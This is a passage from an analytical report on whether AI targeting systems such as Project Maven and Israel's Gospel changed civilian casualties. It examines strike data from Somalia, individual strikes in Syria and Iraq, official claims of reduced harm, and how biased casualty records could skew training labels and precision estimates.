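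Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did so in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States and Russia never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably also begin without them.

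## Civilian harm after AI targeting was introduced

Tests before use can only predict how a targeting system will perform in a war. Once a force has used one for a few years, researchers can compare civilian deaths before and after it was introduced. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published such a comparison for US strikes in Somalia. Recorded civilian deaths more than tripled after Project Maven's software reached the country, but other things changed at about the same time, and it is secret which strikes used the software.

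### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026), drawing on Manson's book. The Intercept ran the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. A summary of it, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), gives Airwars' counts, from which the deaths per strike and the changes follow:

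| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least × 1.4 |

The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.39 and the deaths per strike by a factor of 1.32, so total deaths rose by a factor of 3.16 (2.39 × 1.32). If each strike had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

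Civilian deaths per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. That share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. The average number of deaths per harmful strike fell slightly, from about 2.7 to 2.5.

Chance could explain the higher rate, because so few strikes harmed civilians. If the true risk of harming civilians had not changed, a gap as wide as the one between 9 in 64 and 31 in 153 would still appear more than a quarter of the time. The growth in the number of strikes is much too large for chance to explain.

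### Why the comparison does not show that AI was the cause

On 30 March 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for strikes from near certainty that they would not harm civilians to reasonable certainty. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

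US strikes in Somalia had already increased by the time Maven arrived. The Pentagon reported 14 in 2016 and 35 in 2017, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Amnesty International's *USA/Somalia* counts 34 in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years together, and 47 in 2018. The 2017 figure is equivalent to about 45 a year, so US forces struck about as often in 2018, Maven's first full year, as they had just before it. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports a rise to 63 in 2019. Maven may have contributed to that later rise.

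The "before" period in Airwars' comparison combines about sixteen months under the strict rules with eight under the loose ones. Comparing April to November 2017 with the same months of 2018 would be fairer, because the loose rules applied in both periods but Maven was in use only in the later months. However, each period would contain only a handful of harmful strikes, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

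Comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven's introduction would probably make it appear to reduce deaths in Iraq and Syria, where it also arrived in December 2017. The fiercest battles there, for Mosul and Raqqa, took place in 2016 and 2017, and Airwars reports that coalition strikes killed at least 1,600 civilians in Raqqa alone. Deaths could have fallen afterward because those battles had ended, so a drop would not prove that the software protected civilians.

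The number of strikes that Maven assisted is also classified. Maven can explain little of the increase in Somalia if it assisted only 15 of the 153 strikes there, rather than, say, 140. Shabibi writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

There is still reason to suspect that Maven contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, and its first models performed badly in unfamiliar terrain, sometimes detecting objects with less than 10% accuracy. That figure is not specific to Somalia, and the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, which should have helped there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She writes that the risks of "messing up weren't as high", which suggests that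 the military tried immature software where mistakes would have less serious consequences for it.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to people who claim it did. But secrecy would also hide any benefit, so the Somali figures are weak evidence either way.

### The Barisha strike

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining individual strikes, but very few strikes have been publicly linked to Maven. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

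US aircraft hit a van carrying three men, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The Pentagon called them combatants who had ignored warning shots, although it found no weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020).

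NPR later sued for the military's confidential report on the strike and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi raid* (2023). The warning shots hit the unlit road 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. A pilot thought a second explosion meant there were weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers apparently never spoke to Barakat.

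Central Command opened a second review and said in 2024 that it was nearly finished, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid* (2024). The military has never released the results. Nobody disputes that US forces hit the van and killed two men, but whether the men were civilians is officially unresolved. NPR's account of the confidential report does not mention AI, so the public evidence for Maven's role comes from Manson's book.

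If the book is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which a test of the detector would count as a success. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the CNA study of AI and civilian harm, called the strike a misidentification. Software that detects more vehicles can lead to more mistakes like this if the people using it have no better way to tell who is inside. Even without Maven, US troops might have fired on the van because it was heading towards them.

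### The Iraq strike of February 2024

In the other case, the military accepts that it killed a civilian but not that AI was involved. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." She said Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

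One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the US military judged in late 2024 that it was "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, and confirmed one death in July 2025. The family received a letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened. His brother said they received no compensation from the military.

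When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the command cannot tell which strikes used AI, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that this one did not. None of the hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments that Airwars has read examined the technology used to choose the target.

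Al-Rawi's death is confirmed and Maven's use in the wider operation is documented, but no public evidence connects the two. Public evidence also does not show whether the car was a lawful target or an ordinary car that someone, perhaps relying on a classifier, had misidentified. Airwars says Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts like western Iraq's, but that does not show whether it misidentified this car.

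### Official claims that AI reduces harm

The Israeli military has made the most direct claim of a benefit, saying that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. It gave The Washington Post only a general argument for this, that analysts' work is more accurate when they can compile information better. It offered no casualty figures and no comparison of similar strikes with and without the tools.

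One of the tools could plausibly do what the army claims. It estimates how many civilians are near a target from image recognition on drone footage and the number of phones connecting to nearby masts. An officer who learns that forty people are in a building can wait until they leave. But the software may undercount people whose phones are broken or out of power, and even an accurate count won't protect civilians if the rules allow the attack regardless.

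By several accounts, Israel relaxed those rules during the Gaza war. Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser who has defended Israel's review process, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a senior militant. Later reports put the number at 15 to 20 even for a junior one. The army also cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender suggestion from two pieces to one, according to two people familiar with the work. As in Somalia, commanders loosened safeguards while relying more on AI, so the software's own effect cannot be determined from the death toll.

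The Post reported that an internal audit found one language-processing tool predicted less accurately than a human officer would have. Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so commanders could not allow for the tool's weaknesses. An audit of one tool is weak evidence about the others, but Israel has not published a better result for any of them.

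Palantir makes a similar claim for Maven. It told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, again included no figures. Shyam Sankar, the company's technology chief, describes the benefit differently in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), where he calls the Iran campaign the first large operation that AI made "substantially more productive". Being more productive in this sense means getting more work done, including strikes.

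Evidence of how the software affects civilian harm may become harder to find as its use spreads. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which leaves almost no strikes without it for comparison.

### How more accurate strikes can kill more civilians

Israel's claim could be true of each strike even if AI increased the total number of deaths, because:

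expected civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Suppose a force attacks remote camps and houses in towns. New software halves the civilian deaths per strike in both places, but it also finds many more targets, most of them in towns. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Strikes before | Deaths per strike | Deaths | Strikes with software | Deaths per strike | Deaths |
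|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote camps | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Houses in towns | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| All strikes | 120 | 0.33 | 40 | 300 | 0.37 | 110 |

Each kind of strike kills half as many civilians on average, yet total deaths rise from 40 to 110. The overall average also rises, from 0.33 to 0.37 deaths per strike, because a much larger share of the strikes are in towns. For the same reason, the higher rate in Somalia does not prove that targeting there became less accurate. US forces may have identified targets as well as before but attacked more of them near homes, which the looser rules would have made easier. To find out, researchers would need to compare strikes on similar targets in similar places.

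Target lists can also grow much faster than accuracy improves. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said that analysts once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, which would be 730 times as many over a full year. The army could not have kept attacking them all for long, but even a small part of such an increase would outweigh any realistic gain in accuracy.

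Supporters reply that speed shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. He would be right if an army had a fixed list of targets and stopped after striking them all. The software would then reduce the harm from each strike without adding strikes.

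The reported facts from Gaza suggest that AI targeting increased civilian harm. According to the Post, Israel's prepared list of targets ran low early in the war, and two people familiar with the operation said that AI refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without interruption. Without this AI system, the Gospel, the army would have had to slow down, put more analysts to work or accept weaker evidence. Of these, only accepting weaker evidence would clearly have been worse for civilians than what happened.

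### Casualty records as training data

Developers can also use records of whom strikes killed to improve the software, with the images or phone data that led to each strike as a training example and the recorded result as its label. The records can also provide an estimate of precision, which a commander may use to set the threshold. Bad records could cause damage in both cases, but this has not been documented, because militaries publish almost nothing about whether they use records in these ways.

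Suppose a system marks 1,000 men, of whom 800 are fighters and 200 are civilians, and the force kills them all. It investigates a few complaints, accepts that ten of the dead were civilians and records the other 990 as enemies. The system's true precision was 80%, but precision calculated from the records is 99%. If developers retrain the model on those records, the 190 civilians recorded as enemies will count as correct answers, and people who resemble them will get higher scores. A commander who sees the 99% figure may also decide that it is safe to lower the threshold.

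The records will be biased if investigators presume the dead were combatants. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that a US review of an air strike in Syria had apparently counted all the adult men killed as fighters, whatever they had been doing. Donald Bolduc, a retired US brigadier general, told Amnesty International (2023) that after the 2017 directive, forces in Somalia could target people based on age, gender, location and closeness to Al-Shabaab, the armed group they were fighting. US Africa Command disputed this, according to the Mail & Guardian. Under such a presumption, the military could almost never record an attack on a man as a mistake, so a model trained on the records would have almost no civilian men among its examples of errors.

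On 1 April 2018, US forces hit a pickup truck near El Buur in central Somalia and announced that they had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. They did not correct this until a year later, when they admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). The two were Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes an official review, which found that the analysts had felt under pressure to strike quickly and had disagreed about who was in the truck. The analysts had also logged when each "adult male" got in or out, the Pulitzer Center (2023) reports. Anyone who used the footage and the official result as training data during that year would have labelled a truck carrying a mother and child as a correct target. There is no public evidence that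 Maven was used in this strike or that anyone trained a system on data from it.

### The gap between official and independent counts

US authorities have often accepted far fewer civilian deaths than outside investigators find. By April 2020, Amnesty International (2020) had documented 21 civilian deaths in nine air strikes in Somalia, while US Africa Command had accepted four in all. Later totals differ widely too. The official Somali figure comes from The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*, and the independent one from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*:

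| Campaign | Civilian deaths officially accepted | Airwars' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, against the Islamic State | 1,417 | at least 8,300 |
| Somalia since 2007 | 5, before the 2026 report | 91–167 |
| Yemen, March to May 2025 | 153 | at least 224 |

Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be wrong about who was a civilian or whose aircraft attacked, so it often gives a range of estimates. But even its lowest estimate for Somalia is about 18 times the official figure. If developers used the official count to label their data, most of the strikes that harmed civilians would be labeled as successes.

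The military and independent counts for Yemen are closer because of a Pentagon report that became public in August 2026. In it, the United States acknowledged killing 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). It also acknowledged five deaths in a strike on the capital, Sanaa, where Airwars had at first found three or four. When the military investigates properly, its count can therefore match or exceed an independent one. Airwars had referred all three cases to the military, and its account does not connect any of them to AI.

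The report accepted about two thirds of the deaths that Airwars counted in the campaign, but only three of at least 30 incidents. The number of incidents matters more for training, because each strike gives one labelled example however many people it kills. A developer using only the report would have just three examples of strikes that killed civilians. The large strikes on a port and a prison are also a poor guide to the more common strikes on a misidentified car or house.

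Less information about US strikes in Somalia has been public since 2025, when US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments, according to DeCamp. The command carried out at least 124 strikes that year, about twice its previous record, and at least 104 in 2026 by the start of December. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) cites a Guardian investigation that found US strikes near the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. The command may still make assessments internally, but outsiders cannot compare them with what local people report, or point out the error if those 12 people were recorded as militants.

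One remedy is to label the result of a strike "unknown" until someone has investigated it, and to leave unknown cases out of both training and estimates of precision. This would shrink the training set. It would also over-represent strikes in places that journalists and monitors can reach, so developers would still need someone to investigate a random sample of the other strikes.

The military also has to connect each result to the software that contributed to it. Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If strike files had included that disclosure, the model version, the score and the threshold, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi. Researchers with access to the files could also compare civilian harm in similar strikes with and without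 AI, which nobody could do for Somalia.
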